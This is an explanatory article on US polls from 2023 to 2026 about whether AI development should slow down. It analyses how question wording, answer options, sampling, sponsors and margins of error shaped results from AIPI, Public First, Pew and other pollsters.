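# Survey support for slowing the overall pace of AI development, 2023 to 2026

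## What polls about the pace of AI ask, and how to read them

Since early 2023, pollsters have asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast and whether its development should slow down. Most of these polls are American, and in most of them more people take the slower side than the faster one, though the margin varies widely. In March 2023, the British research firm Public First (2023) found that 33% of American adults favoured slowing AI down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% thought development was too fast in the AIMS survey, which academics ran a few months later. That summer, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, announced in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) that 72% of voters wanted a slowdown. Gallup got 80% in 2025, and in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel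 Wave 187* (2026), 63% of adults said AI is advancing too quickly.

The differences between the 33%, the 49% and the 72% must come mostly from what the pollsters asked, whom they asked and which answers they allowed. All three figures date from within a few months of one another, so a slow shift in public opinion can't explain the differences.

### Three kinds of question

In a *pace question*, pollsters ask people to judge the present speed of AI (the examples here are invented): "Is AI advancing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace?" In a *slow-down question*, they ask what should happen next: "Should we slow AI development, speed it up or carry on as now?" In a *trade-off question*, they tie each speed to a consequence: "Would you rather have safer AI that arrives later, or powerful AI soon with more accidents?"

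The 49% and 63% figures come from pace questions, the 33% and 72% from slow-down questions, and Gallup's 80% from a trade-off question. So the kind of question matters, but it doesn't explain all of the differences, since the widest gap within 2023 is between two slow-down questions.

Attaching a consequence to an answer can change opinion a lot. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The usual trade-off question about AI attaches a benefit, safety, to slower development, so the wording probably raises support for slowing down. That doesn't make the question unfair, because real policies have costs and benefits, and leaving them out would also be unrealistic. But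 the result measures support for a particular trade-off, and respondents who doubt that slower development would be safer can't say so.

Questions about AI's pace are easy to confuse with questions about slowing it down, and headlines often treat a "too fast" answer as a demand for action. Respondents who answer "too fast" are comparing AI's speed with some standard, such as what society can absorb, what feels safe or what the law can handle. They may want AI to slow down, or they may want something else to change. For example, someone who thinks AI is changing her trade faster than colleges can retrain people may answer "too fast" but oppose any government attempt to slow AI, because she expects officials to do it badly, thinks other countries would carry on, or would prefer that colleges move faster.

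Many people hold views that could lead them to reason this way. In the Pew Research Center survey where 63% answered "too quickly", 67% had not too much confidence, or none, that the US government could regulate AI effectively. Those shares total 130%, so at least 30% of adults must have given both answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running compilation, lists a similar result from an April 2023 Fox News poll of registered voters. In that poll, 76% thought it very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence in its ability to do so properly.

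The Fox result also shows that distrust of government doesn't amount to opposition to regulation, since many voters evidently wanted regulation from a government they did not expect to manage it well. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), the report on the AIMS survey, also found support for government-led regulation alongside low trust in governments. A person who answers "too fast" may therefore support or oppose government action. Slow-down questions don't fully settle this either. In the Public First wording, "we" should look to slow the technology, and a respondent can take "we" to mean Congress, the companies or humanity at large.

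Slower development also differs from a halt, because under a general slowdown work continues at a lower speed. A six-month pause stops certain work for a fixed time, a moratorium stops it until some authority lifts the order, and a ban stops it with no planned end. People do distinguish between these options. In the Public First poll, 48% rated a ban on new AI research a bad idea and 24% a good one.

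### Who answers

Readers can check a poll using two documents. The *topline* gives the exact wording of each question with the overall results, and is the first thing to look for when a headline figure seems high. A *crosstab* is a table that splits the answers by group. Public First, for instance, published every answer by age, ethnicity, sex, region, education and party.

Where the respondents came from also matters. For a *probability panel*, the pollster picks home addresses or telephone numbers at random, invites the people there to join, and surveys them repeatedly, usually online. Pew uses this kind of panel. An *opt-in panel* consists of volunteers who join through advertisements, through reward sites or on their own initiative. YouGov, which carried out the AIPI survey, uses this kind. Both kinds of pollster then weight the answers, counting some respondents as more than one person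 and others as less, so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and education.

Weighting only partly corrects for an unrepresentative sample. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared results from three probability panels and three opt-in samples with official figures on 28 subjects, such as employment, health and voting. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Some of the opt-in errors were much larger, such as a 16-point overestimate of the share of adults receiving food stamps. Probability panels recruit at random, but the people who agree to join are unusually civic-minded, and all three panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points.

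It is hard to say how far this carries over to opinions about AI, because there is no official count of people who think AI is moving too fast from which to compute the error. Both kinds of sample did well on how people voted in 2020, which is perhaps closer to an opinion than receiving food stamps is. An error of 5 or 6 points would matter a lot for a result of 52% but not much for one of 72%.

Polls also differ in the population they represent. "Adults" includes people who cannot vote or never do. "Registered voters" excludes anyone not on the electoral roll, and "likely voters" are those the pollster expects to vote. The AIPI figure is a share of voters, while the Pew figure is a share of all adults. YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023) sampled adult citizens, which excludes immigrants without citizenship.

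Who paid for a poll also matters, because a sponsor can get a convenient number without falsifying anything, just by choosing the question. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), an overview of that year's polls, describes AIPI as a pro-caution advocacy organisation and warns that Public First may have an agenda too.

### Which answers are on offer

A *forced choice* gives the respondent two substantive answers and no "not sure". Readers can often recognize one because the two shares add up to 100%. For example, in a July 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll listed by AI Impacts, 79% wanted more regulation of AI and 21% wanted less. Some of those people presumably had no view, or were content with the current level, but had to choose one of the two answers.

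A *middle option* lets respondents who are content with the current pace say so. On a question about pace it is "about the right pace", and on a question about slowing down it is "continue at the same pace". When Public First offered such an option, more people chose it than chose slowing down. The answers offered strongly influence what respondents say. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked people which issue had mattered most to their vote. Among those given a list that included "the economy", 58% chose it, compared with 35% who named it when answering in their own words.

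A *"not sure" option* gives undecided people an answer to choose, as the middle option does for people content with the current pace, and offering one tends to lower the other shares. The results also depend on whether the percentages include people without an opinion. If a fifth of a sample has no opinion, then 48% of all respondents is 60% of those with an opinion, and a pollster can accurately publish either number. Pauketat and colleagues used both bases in a single table, leaving out people without an opinion for their agree-or-disagree items but counting all respondents for their pace question. Anyone comparing two polls has to check first which base each one uses.

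*Acquiescence* is some respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they see. If a poll asks people whether they agree that "AI development should slow down," a few of those who agree would also have agreed with the opposite statement. Pew notes that this tendency is more common among less educated and less informed respondents, and recommends asking people to choose between two alternative statements instead. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* describes the same problem in surveys that measure belief in conspiracies by asking people to agree or disagree.

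Earlier questions can affect how people answer later ones. In December 2008, 78% of Americans told Pew they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but 88% did when Pew had just asked them about President Bush's performance. People are likely to answer a question about the pace of AI more gloomily after ten questions about deepfakes and job losses than if it were asked without them. In the Public First tables, the slow-down question comes directly after one on the main benefits of advanced AI and one on its main risks, which seems about as balanced as possible.

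### The margin of error

Even a perfect question put to a perfect random sample gives a slightly wrong answer, because a different thousand people would have answered a little differently. The *margin of error* is the size of that wobble, or what Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call "wiggle room". For a single percentage the formula is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share as a decimal and n the number of people in the sample. The 1.96 sets the level of confidence: if a pollster repeated the same survey 100 times, the result would fall within the margin of the true figure in about 95 of them. With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is 3.1 points. It shrinks slowly as samples grow, so that halving it takes four times as many people.

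To judge a change between two separate polls, one needs the margin for the difference. If m₁ and m₂ are the margins of the two polls, it is

√(m₁² + m₂²)

Suppose a pollster surveys 1,000 people in spring and another 1,000 in autumn, and the share answering "too fast" rises from 65% to 69%. The spring margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/1,000), or 2.96 points, and the autumn margin, calculated the same way, is 2.87 points. The margin for the difference is √(2.96² + 2.87²), or about 4.1 points. Since the observed rise is 4 points, the real change could be anywhere from about zero to 8 points, and a headline about growing alarm would be premature.

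Franklin's *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls* (2002, revised 2007) gives a nearly identical example from real polls. President Bush's approval fell from 36% to 32% between two polls of about 1,000 people, but the margin of error for the change was 4.15 points, slightly more than the drop. A longer run of polls is a better guide than any pair. According to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, a gradual rise over several polls can be evidence of a real trend even when each step is within the margin.

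These formulas assume a simple random sample, and weighting widens the true margin. When some respondents count as two people and others as half of one, the sample carries less information than its size suggests. Statisticians express this loss as a *design effect*. In an example from Langer Research's online calculator, *MoE Machine*, 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5 carry only as much information as 667 unweighted ones, and the margin grows from 3.1 points to 3.8. With that design effect in both polls of the invented example, the margin for the difference rises to about 5 points, so the 4-point rise is well within it. Careful pollsters include the design effect in the margins they report. YouGov gave ±3.6 points for its 1,000 citizens in August 2023, and Pew gives ±1.6 for the 5,119 adults in its 2026 survey, both about a sixth wider than the simple formula gives. Langer Research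 warns that many published polls leave the adjustment out.

Groups in a crosstab have wider margins of error than the whole sample. Public First's table has a column for 97 Asian Americans, for whom the formula gives a margin of about 10 points either way. Langer (2008) wrote in *Sampling Error* that ABC News would report only groups of roughly 100 or more.

Strictly, the margin of sampling error applies only to random samples, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) from AAPOR, the pollsters' professional association. When a pollster reports a plus-or-minus figure for an opt-in panel, its accuracy depends on a model of how the volunteers resemble everybody else. No margin covers errors caused by bad wording or by people who never respond. Election polls give an idea of how much such errors can add. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, checked 10,443 American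 election polls against the results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, where 5% should have.

Chance alone can't explain the spread among the polls on AI. Public First's 33% came from 2,052 people and AIPI's 72% from 1,001, so the margin of error for the difference is about 3.4 points. Even tripled to allow for weighting, volunteer respondents and other sources of error, that margin is only about a quarter of the 39-point gap. The rest comes from some mixture of the wording, the answers offered, the population sampled and four months of news about AI. Because the two polls differ in all of these, comparing them can't show how much each contributed. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster has to put two versions of a question to random halves of the same sample, as Pew often does.

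## The AI Policy Institute's polls since 2023

AIPI launched in August 2023, announcing in its launch release that 72% of voters preferred slowing down the development of AI and 8% preferred speeding it up. Daniel Colson founded the think tank to measure public opinion on AI and to press for rules against extreme risks. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online for the institute from 18 to 21 July 2023, with a margin of error of ±3.3 points. According to EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023), YouGov weighted the sample by gender, age, race or ethnicity, education and region, using Census Bureau data.

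The headline's 72% and 8% probably come from different survey items. In AI Impacts' item-by-item compilation of the results, 72% favored slowing development and deployment and 12% favored quickening them. On another item, 82% favored going slowly and 8% favored speeding up. No item in the compilation pairs 72% with 8%. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*, a news story about the launch, gave the pair as 82% and 8%. The release is also inconsistent about the share of voters who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, giving 83% at the top and 86% further down.

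There is some evidence against this explanation. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives 72% to 8% for one question and 72% to 15% for a more detailed version of it. The first pair could come from AIPI's release, but the 15% doesn't match anything in AI Impacts' list. Whichever of the three figures for the faster side is right, the 72% on the slower side was about five to nine times as large.

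### What the wording did in July 2023

The choice of question matters far more than the stray 8%. The table gives the items on speed or caution from AIPI's polls. The 2023 wordings follow AI Impacts, except December's, which comes from an AIPI release. The 2024 wordings come from AIPI's toplines.

| Poll | What respondents chose between | Slower or more cautious | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
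| July 2023 | "We should go slowly and deliberately", or speed up development (after brief arguments) | 82% | 8% |
| July 2023 | "Slow down the development and deployment" of AI, or develop and deploy it more quickly | 72% | 12% |
| July 2023 | Agree or disagree: good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% |
| September 2023 | Caution to reduce risks, or avoiding too much caution to see benefits | 71% | 29% |
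| December 2023 | Whether government should make sure companies don't go too fast | about 2 to 1 | |
| May 2024 | Agree or disagree: same statement as in July 2023 | 50% | 33% |
| May 2024 | Progress should be going slower, or faster | 83% | 17% |

The three July items show the effect of wording best, because YouGov asked them of one sample over the same four days. The 20-point gap between them must therefore come from the questions themselves, and perhaps their order in the questionnaire, rather than from differences in the panel or the news.

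The wording of the slower option in the 82% question makes it appealing. "Deliberately" describes care as much as speed, so voters who are content with the present pace but want companies to be careful can choose it, while the other answer mentions only speed. Respondents also read brief arguments first, but AI Impacts doesn't reproduce them, so it's hard to say whether they raised or lowered the figure.

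The 72% item omits "deliberately", and AI Impacts mentions no arguments. The item also covers deployment, meaning the release and use of AI, as well as development. That could attract people who don't mind laboratories working fast but dislike finding chatbots in their bank or their child's school. Even so, support for the slower side was 10 points lower. Omitting "deliberately", which made the slower option sound better, may explain much of the difference, though the missing arguments could too.

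For the 62% item, respondents instead judged a single statement, a format that invites acquiescence and should have raised agreement. But the statement is also much stronger. It covers stopping AI progress as well as significantly slowing it, so anyone who wants AI to develop only a little more slowly has reason to disagree. It also doesn't specify who would slow or stop AI, so a voter can agree without supporting any law. On another item in the same survey, 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it.

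If YouGov asked everyone all of these questions, at least 20% of voters wanted to go "slowly and deliberately" but didn't agree that a stop or a significant slowdown would be good. Of the 26% who disagreed with the statement, at most 8 points can have come from people who chose "speed up" in the first item. The rest presumably liked the current pace or wanted a milder slowdown. Rejecting a sharp slowdown is therefore poor evidence that someone wants AI to go faster. Most voters (77%) thought AI progress would be faster over the next two years, and 6% thought it would be slower.

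### From September 2023 to May 2024

AIPI (2023) used YouGov again for its next survey, of 1,118 voters, from 2 to 6 September 2023, with a margin of error of ±3.2 points. In the question closest to the pace of AI, 71% chose a more cautious approach with fewer risks, and 29% chose a less cautious one with more benefits. These figures add up to 100%, so voters evidently had no "not sure" option. That and the mention of benefits probably explain why the less cautious answer did better than "speed up" had done in July. *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, another AIPI release from the same survey, has no result on pace. Its nearest finding is that 67% wanted to restrict the power of AI models.

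The December poll is the weakest of the series as evidence on pace. AIPI surveyed 1,222 people on 13 December 2023, with a margin of error of ±4.2 points. In its release, AIPI described them as both "U.S. adults" and voters, and didn't name a polling firm. It reported that respondents agreed by 2 to 1 that it is the government's role to make sure AI companies don't go too fast, but did not include percentages or the exact wording in the release. The question also mixes views on speed with trust in government.

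AIPI also described the 64% who wanted EU-style testing requirements in the United States as "prioritizing safety over speed". But people can support testing without wanting slower development, even though testing may well slow releases.

In May 2024, AIPI asked two questions about pace in a survey of 1,053 respondents from web panels, with a margin of error of ±4.9 points. Half of the respondents agreed that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly, 33% disagreed and 17% weren't sure. Four questions later, they had to say whether progress should be going faster or slower, with no third answer, and 83% said slower.

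Half of the sample disagreed with the strong statement or weren't sure, and only 17% chose "faster". So at least 33% of all respondents chose "slower" without having agreed that a stop or significant slowdown would be good, and at least 16% chose "slower" after disagreeing. Among independents, more disagreed with the statement than agreed, by 43% to 35%, yet 80% then chose "slower".

Some of these people may want a modest slowdown. Others may be happy with the present pace and have picked "slower" only because it was closer to their view than "faster". The toplines don't separate the two groups, so the 83% should not be read as the share of Americans who want AI to slow down. It does show that very few people choose "faster" when they have to pick one or the other.

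### The one repeated question

In these polls, AIPI asked only one pace item twice in the same words, the statement about stopping or significantly slowing AI progress. Agreement fell from 62% in July 2023 to 50% in May 2024. Combining the published margins of error gives a margin of √(3.3² + 4.9²), or about 5.9 points, for the difference. The 12-point drop is about twice that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

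A change of sample is a more likely one. YouGov drew the first sample from its own panel. The May toplines name no firm, and the weighting was different: it took in how people voted in 2020 and how engaged they were with the survey. The margins suggest that it was also much heavier. For an even split, the formula for the margin of error can be turned round to give the number of unweighted interviews a poll is worth:

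n = (0.98/m)²

where m is the margin as a decimal. YouGov's ±3.3 points correspond to about 880 interviews, not far below the 1,001 it carried out. AIPI's ±4.9 points correspond to 400, out of 1,053. If the margin includes the effect of weighting, as its size suggests, then some respondents in May counted for several times as much as others, and the result depended heavily on a fairly small number of people.

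AIPI repeated other statements too. The share who agreed "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence" barely changed, from 55% to 53%. Agreement that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves fell from 82% to 73%, but disagreement rose by only a point, so nearly all of the change was a rise in "not sure" answers. The May respondents seem to have been more willing to say they didn't know, which explains only part of the fall in support for slowing AI. Among people with an opinion, agreement still fell from about 70% to 60%.

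Either support for a sharp slowdown weakened over those ten months while fear of AI stayed the same, or the May sample happened to include more people who disliked this proposal. Two polls from different panels are not enough to tell which. Measured support on AIPI's own question still fell from a clear majority to half by the second poll, a result that receives less attention than the 72%.

### Policy questions from 2025 onward

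From 2025 on, AIPI's toplines contain no direct question about pace and instead compare kinds of regulation. In January 2025, AIPI surveyed 1,228 respondents from web panels (±3.5 points) and asked them to choose between two approaches at a time. The strictest approach was a ban on building systems larger than existing ones until research showed they would be safe. Respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%, with 34% not sure, but they preferred safety mandates for developers to the ban by 58% to 20%.

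Many people will choose a drastic measure such as a ban if the only alternative is to do nothing, but judging by these two results, most of them appear to prefer something milder when it is available. Although a ban isn't a slowdown, the same may be true of people who choose "slower" when the only other answer is "faster".

AIPI's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports the next and largest survey, of 2,830 likely voters in January 2026, with a margin of error of ±2.4 points. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 62% to 20%. Support was 14 points higher than a year earlier, but AIPI had replaced "larger" systems with "more powerful" ones in the question and now described its sample as likely voters. The share who weren't sure had also fallen from 34% to 18%, which accounts for most of the rise. Among people with an opinion, support was 73% in the first poll and 76% in the second.

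In June 2026 AIPI surveyed another 1,007 likely voters (±4.2 points), repeating word for word the choice between a ban and regulatory guardrails. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that 66% chose guardrails and 21% the ban, almost unchanged from 64% and 22% in January. The two polls also used similar samples and weighting, so they are the cleanest comparison over time in the series. However, the question isn't about the pace of AI development.

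In the June question closest to the issue of pace, respondents chose between two roles for the federal government. It could avoid new review requirements and focus on helping American companies "develop AI quickly", or it could review advanced models for serious risks before their release. Respondents preferred review by 69% to 19%. Reviews would probably delay some products, and many respondents must have realised this, but a person could want both quick development and a safety check at the end of it.

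Several other questions mention slower development as a drawback. In both 2026 polls, AIPI described a plan to make AI companies protect their systems against theft by foreign governments, and added that critics say it could "slow down development". Support was 68% in January and 70% in June, with 14% opposed each time. A bill requiring safety tests, which opponents say would slow innovation, had 76% support in January and 71% in June. So most voters will accept some delay in return for a specific protection. The polls don't show how much delay they would accept, because AIPI never gave a length of time or a price.

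### Does the sponsor spoil the polls?

AIPI has a stake in these results and says so openly. Its launch release described its core mission as demonstrating "that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". In the same release, AIPI promised to advocate a cautious approach and argued that the field needed an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion". A group whose mission is to demonstrate a finding has an obvious motive to write questions that produce it. AIPI also chooses which result to put in the headline, and at the launch it chose 72% rather than 62%.

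Critics can also point to the wording and order of AIPI's questions. In June 2026, AIPI asked likely voters whether they agreed with a statement that begins by asserting "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and then calls on Congress to address it. Agreement was 84%, but respondents who doubted the risk and still wanted Congress to be careful had no good way to say so. In the question about the government's role, the safety answer lists cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, while the answer about developing AI quickly has no comparable list of benefits, such as new medicines. In May 2024, 83% favored slower progress in a question that came after statements about being afraid of AI and about untrustworthy executives. Before those two statements, AIPI had asked about stopping or significantly slowing AI, and support was 50%. The wording probably explains most of that gap,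 but the order may also have contributed.

These criticisms are possible because AIPI publishes its questions. AIPI's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes, international standards* (2023), the second release from the July survey, pointed readers to the full toplines and crosstabs, and AIPI has continued the practice. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) includes the complete wording of the June questions, and one of the report's stated aims was to test whether voters' preferences hold when the wording changes. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) also shows some weaknesses in the sample. Only 55 of the 1,007 respondents were Hispanic, too few to report separately, and AIPI weighted them up to 11% of the total, so each counted roughly twice.

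YouGov recruited and weighted the respondents for AIPI's surveys in July and September 2023, which makes it hard to argue that AIPI picked a friendly sample. But YouGov's involvement doesn't make AIPI's questions neutral, and it is documented only for those two surveys. AIPI's later documents refer to "web panels" without naming a company, so readers have to take more on trust. The later samples aren't necessarily bad, and AIPI adjusted the 2026 ones for people who failed attention checks, which are questions that catch respondents who click without reading.

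The best answer to the objection is that AIPI published its lower results along with its higher ones, the 62% with the 82% and the 50% with the 83%. It also repeated the agree-or-disagree statement after it produced the lowest figure in July 2023, when an organisation that wanted only alarming numbers could have dropped it. The preference for guardrails over a ban is weaker evidence of candour, since AIPI campaigns for guardrails.

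The objection is therefore a strong reason not to quote any single AIPI percentage as the level of public support for a slowdown, but a much weaker reason to doubt the direction of the results. The slower or more cautious side led on every item, with both friendly and unfriendly wording, and its smallest lead was 50% to 33%. When AIPI offered faster development as a plain alternative to slower, no more than 17% chose it. Pollsters with no position on AI policy, including Pew (63%), have since found majorities on the slower side too.

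Neither AIPI's toplines nor AI Impacts' list shows any AIPI pace item with an answer for keeping AI development at its current pace. In the 72% item, 16% of voters chose neither slowing down nor speeding up, so at most 16% chose the current pace, if that answer was offered. Four months earlier, when Public First explicitly offered that answer, 39% chose it.

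## Polls of 2023 and 2024 that found smaller majorities or none

Public First surveyed 2,052 American adults online from 8 to 19 March 2023 and found that 39% favoured continuing AI development at the current pace, 33% favoured slowing it down and 11% favoured accelerating it, while 16% didn't know. Respondents were asked which of three views was closest to their own. Each view began "given the potential risks and benefits from advanced AI" and said that "we" should accelerate development, continue "around the same pace as we do now", or slow it down. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), the firm's report on the poll, names no outside client.

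A lead of 6 points is small enough to check against the margin of error. For the gap between two answers to the same question, the margin is

1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

which comes to 3.7 points here. Weighting widens it, partly because each of the 134 Hispanic respondents counted on average as almost three people. But the margin would reach 6 points only if weighting cut the value of the sample by more than 60%, so the current pace probably did have a real lead.

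The two questions before this one asked about AI's benefits and risks, but Public First's tables show the same list of answers for both, made up of harms such as unemployment, misinformation and an AI that tries to take over or destroy civilisation. This could be a mistake in the tables. But a quarter of respondents answered "don't know" to the benefits question, twice as many as for risks, which would be expected if the list offered them only harms. If they did see this list both times, they read about harms twice just before the question about slowing down, and still only a third wanted to slow down.

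### What the "same pace" answer did

Public First didn't ask the question without its middle option, so the poll doesn't show how the 39% who chose it would otherwise have answered. If 17 of those 39 points had gone to slowing, support for slowing would have reached half of the sample. If the 39% had split 3 to 1 for slowing, like the people who picked a side, about 62% would have chosen slowing and 21% accelerating. If they had all chosen slowing, the result would have been 72% to 11%.

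That last result is almost identical to the 72% to 12% that AI Impacts lists for a July 2023 AIPI question. The match may be a coincidence, since the polls differ in other ways, but they don't necessarily contradict each other. If a third of the public want a slowdown and four in ten are content with the current pace, a poll could find either result, depending on whether it lets people answer that they are content.

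People who are content with the current pace may still choose "slower" when they have to pick a side. Similarly, a passenger who is comfortable at 60 miles an hour but can only tell the driver to speed up or slow down will say "slow down" if she worries more about a crash than about arriving late.

The middle option can also mislead in the other direction, by attracting people who have no real view. The Public First poll offered "don't know" as an answer, but some people dislike admitting ignorance, and "around the same pace" is a safe choice. According to Dupont and colleagues, 27% of the public had first heard of AI within the past year. The current pace was also hard to judge in March 2023, because OpenAI released GPT-4 while the survey was running. 42% of respondents thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 6% thought it was slower. Those who chose "around the same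 pace" that month may not have wanted the pace of 2024.

The firm offered the same three answers again in May 2024. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a third wanted to slow down, about a third wanted the current pace, and a small minority wanted to accelerate. ITIF's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024) describes the sample as over 2,000 American adults. Over the same period, the share who felt worried about AI rose from 32% to 37%, and the share who felt scared rose from 19% to 23%. Support for slowing down seems to have stayed near a third, although the figure is rounded and could have changed by a few points.

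The second poll may not be an exact repeat of the first. Dupont and colleagues present the 2024 result as a view on superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human. That probably sounds more alarming than "advanced AI", so if respondents also had superintelligence in mind, it is more surprising that support for slowing down didn't rise.

In the same polls, the firm also asked about a ban on new AI research. In 2023 people rated a ban on a seven-point scale. In 2024 the firm replaced the scale and let people say that a ban wasn't necessary now but might be later. Opposition fell from 48% to 35%, while support barely changed, with 22% wanting a ban immediately. The milder answer seems to have attracted mostly people who would otherwise have opposed a ban, though the change of scale makes this uncertain.

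### Two messages instead of three answers

Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found a majority for slowing AI in the same month as Public First's first poll. AI Impacts dates the survey to 24 March 2023 and gives the sample as 1,194 likely voters. In the survey, 56% agreed with a message in favour of slowing AI and 35% with a message against it. Kacholia's *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* describes the 56% as preferring a slowdown even if it reduced short-term growth and international competitiveness.

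In a test of paired messages, a pollster writes a short argument for each side and asks people which one they agree with. Campaigns use such tests to find out which arguments win. The format limits acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, and lets people hear both sides, as they would in a real debate.

But a debate gives people time to think and hear replies, while a message test measures their reaction to two paragraphs they have just read. The result depends on how well the pollster wrote each one. It is also a poor guide to what people thought beforehand, and many of these voters can't have had much of an opinion, since Kacholia reports that 55% had heard "nothing at all" about ChatGPT. For them, the 56% is better read as a forecast of how the argument might go than as a measure of what they already wanted.

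Respondents who chose the slower side had to accept a drawback, which makes its majority more impressive. But AI Impacts cautions that Data for Progress may have an agenda and that its decision to release a survey may depend on the results. Selective release can mislead readers even when every published poll was conducted honestly, because they don't see the polls with opposite results.

Support for slowing was 23 points higher in the Data for Progress poll than in Public First's (56% against 33%), but the other side was also 24 points higher (35% against 11%). The people in the middle and some of the undecided seem to have split about evenly. The other side in the Data for Progress poll only had to oppose slowing down, which someone who likes the current pace can do without wanting to "accelerate". The samples differ, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it's right, removing the middle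 option helps the slower side most when the alternative is speeding up, and much less when the alternative is keeping the current pace.

A few weeks later, Ipsos asked 1,008 Americans which of two risks was bigger. According to AI Impacts' summary, 75% chose the "unchecked development of AI" and 21% chose government regulation that slows development. The wording made it harder to oppose slowing, because "unchecked" implies that nobody is controlling the technology. Some of the 75% may have wanted only a few checks.

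### The AIMS pace question

In the 2023 supplement to the AIMS survey, more respondents thought AI development was too fast (49%) than thought the pace was fine (30%), while 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% weren't sure. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July. The margin of error was about 3 points, so the true share for "too fast" could be slightly above or below half. Among respondents who gave an opinion, about 60% chose "too fast".

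Part of the difference from Public First's result probably comes from asking about the pace of AI development rather than about slowing it down. The news had also changed. In late March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and in May many prominent researchers signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. We can't tell from the two polls whether the wording or the news mattered more.

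Support for slowing seemed to be much higher on another AIMS item, where 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development. The institute also asked the question in reverse, and 37% opposed such regulation. Both percentages exclude people without an opinion, so they should total 100%. They total 108%, probably because some respondents agreed with whichever version they saw.

Averaging the two versions roughly corrects for acquiescence. On the first, 71% were in favour, and on the reversed one, 63% declined to oppose the policy, which gives an average of 67%. These percentages exclude people with no opinion. If they made up about 19% of the sample, as on the pace question, then 67% of the rest is 54% of the whole sample. The two adjustments reduce the gap between the two items from 22 points to about 5, though the exact figure depends on the assumed 19%.

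The pace question doesn't seem to have been repeated exactly. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the main paper on the survey, covers one wave from 2021 and two from 2023, and the pace question appeared only in the 2023 supplement. The 49% is therefore a single reading from mid-2023 and can't show whether opinion has changed.

### The few questions from 2024

A plain pace question seems to be missing from the American polls of 2024. Pollsters did ask a few times what should happen next.

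The polling firm Verasight asked the most even-handed of these questions in a survey of 1,000 adults from 18 to 24 January (*More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*). Respondents read one sentence about how speeding up would bring better lives and richer economies, and one about how slowing down would address safety risks and the threat to workers' livelihoods. They then placed themselves on a scale from 1 (speed up) to 7 (slow down).

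On this scale, 47% chose the slower side, 24% the faster side and 29% the midpoint. The margin of error was 3.5 points, so the slower side had a clear lead but probably no majority. The average answer works out at 4.6, slightly on the slower side of the midpoint. Still, 24% chose the extreme slow-down answer and about 10% the extreme speed-up answer. The midpoint had no label, so people may have chosen it because they wanted the current pace, found both arguments convincing or did not know what to think.

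Verasight recruits its panel partly through random home addresses and partly through text messages and online advertising, so it falls between the probability and opt-in panels described earlier. There is no obvious reason to think this recruitment favoured either side on the question.

From 11 to 14 May, the polling firm McLaughlin & Associates surveyed 2,000 registered voters online with Gingrich360, the company of the former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The survey asked about policy rather than pace. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports that 19% preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible", 66% preferred policies that "put limits on its development" and 15% didn't know, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. After questions about China becoming the world leader in AI, the share for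 the quickest development rose to 33%.

The 66% who favored limits shouldn't count as support for a slowdown, since a voter could want limits such as a ban on certain weapons while hoping that medical AI arrives soon. The option to develop AI "as quickly as possible" was also extreme, since it excluded people who want fast development with a few rules. The 19% figure for that option is more informative. America's New Majority Project says the threat from China can soften support for restrictions, so it had little reason to play down enthusiasm for rapid development, but it still calls rapid development "still a minority position".

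In 2024, rapid development had more support than slowing down on one question, which asked about a trade-off with international competition. In Public First's May survey, run in partnership with the Center for Data Innovation, 43% wanted the United States to stay at the technological frontier by developing new systems rapidly, according to Dupont and colleagues. 35% wanted responsible development, even if it meant "slowing down and letting other countries like China take the lead". About a fifth didn't know.

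The Center is affiliated with ITIF, a think tank whose stated mission includes accelerating innovation, so its interest is roughly the opposite of AIPI's. The wording also favours speed, because respondents who chose responsible development had to accept that China might lead, while those who chose the frontier didn't have to accept any accident or loss of control. TIME reported on a poll in which a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing China without domestic regulation. The two results are compatible, because many people may want the United States to stay ahead and to have rules at home.

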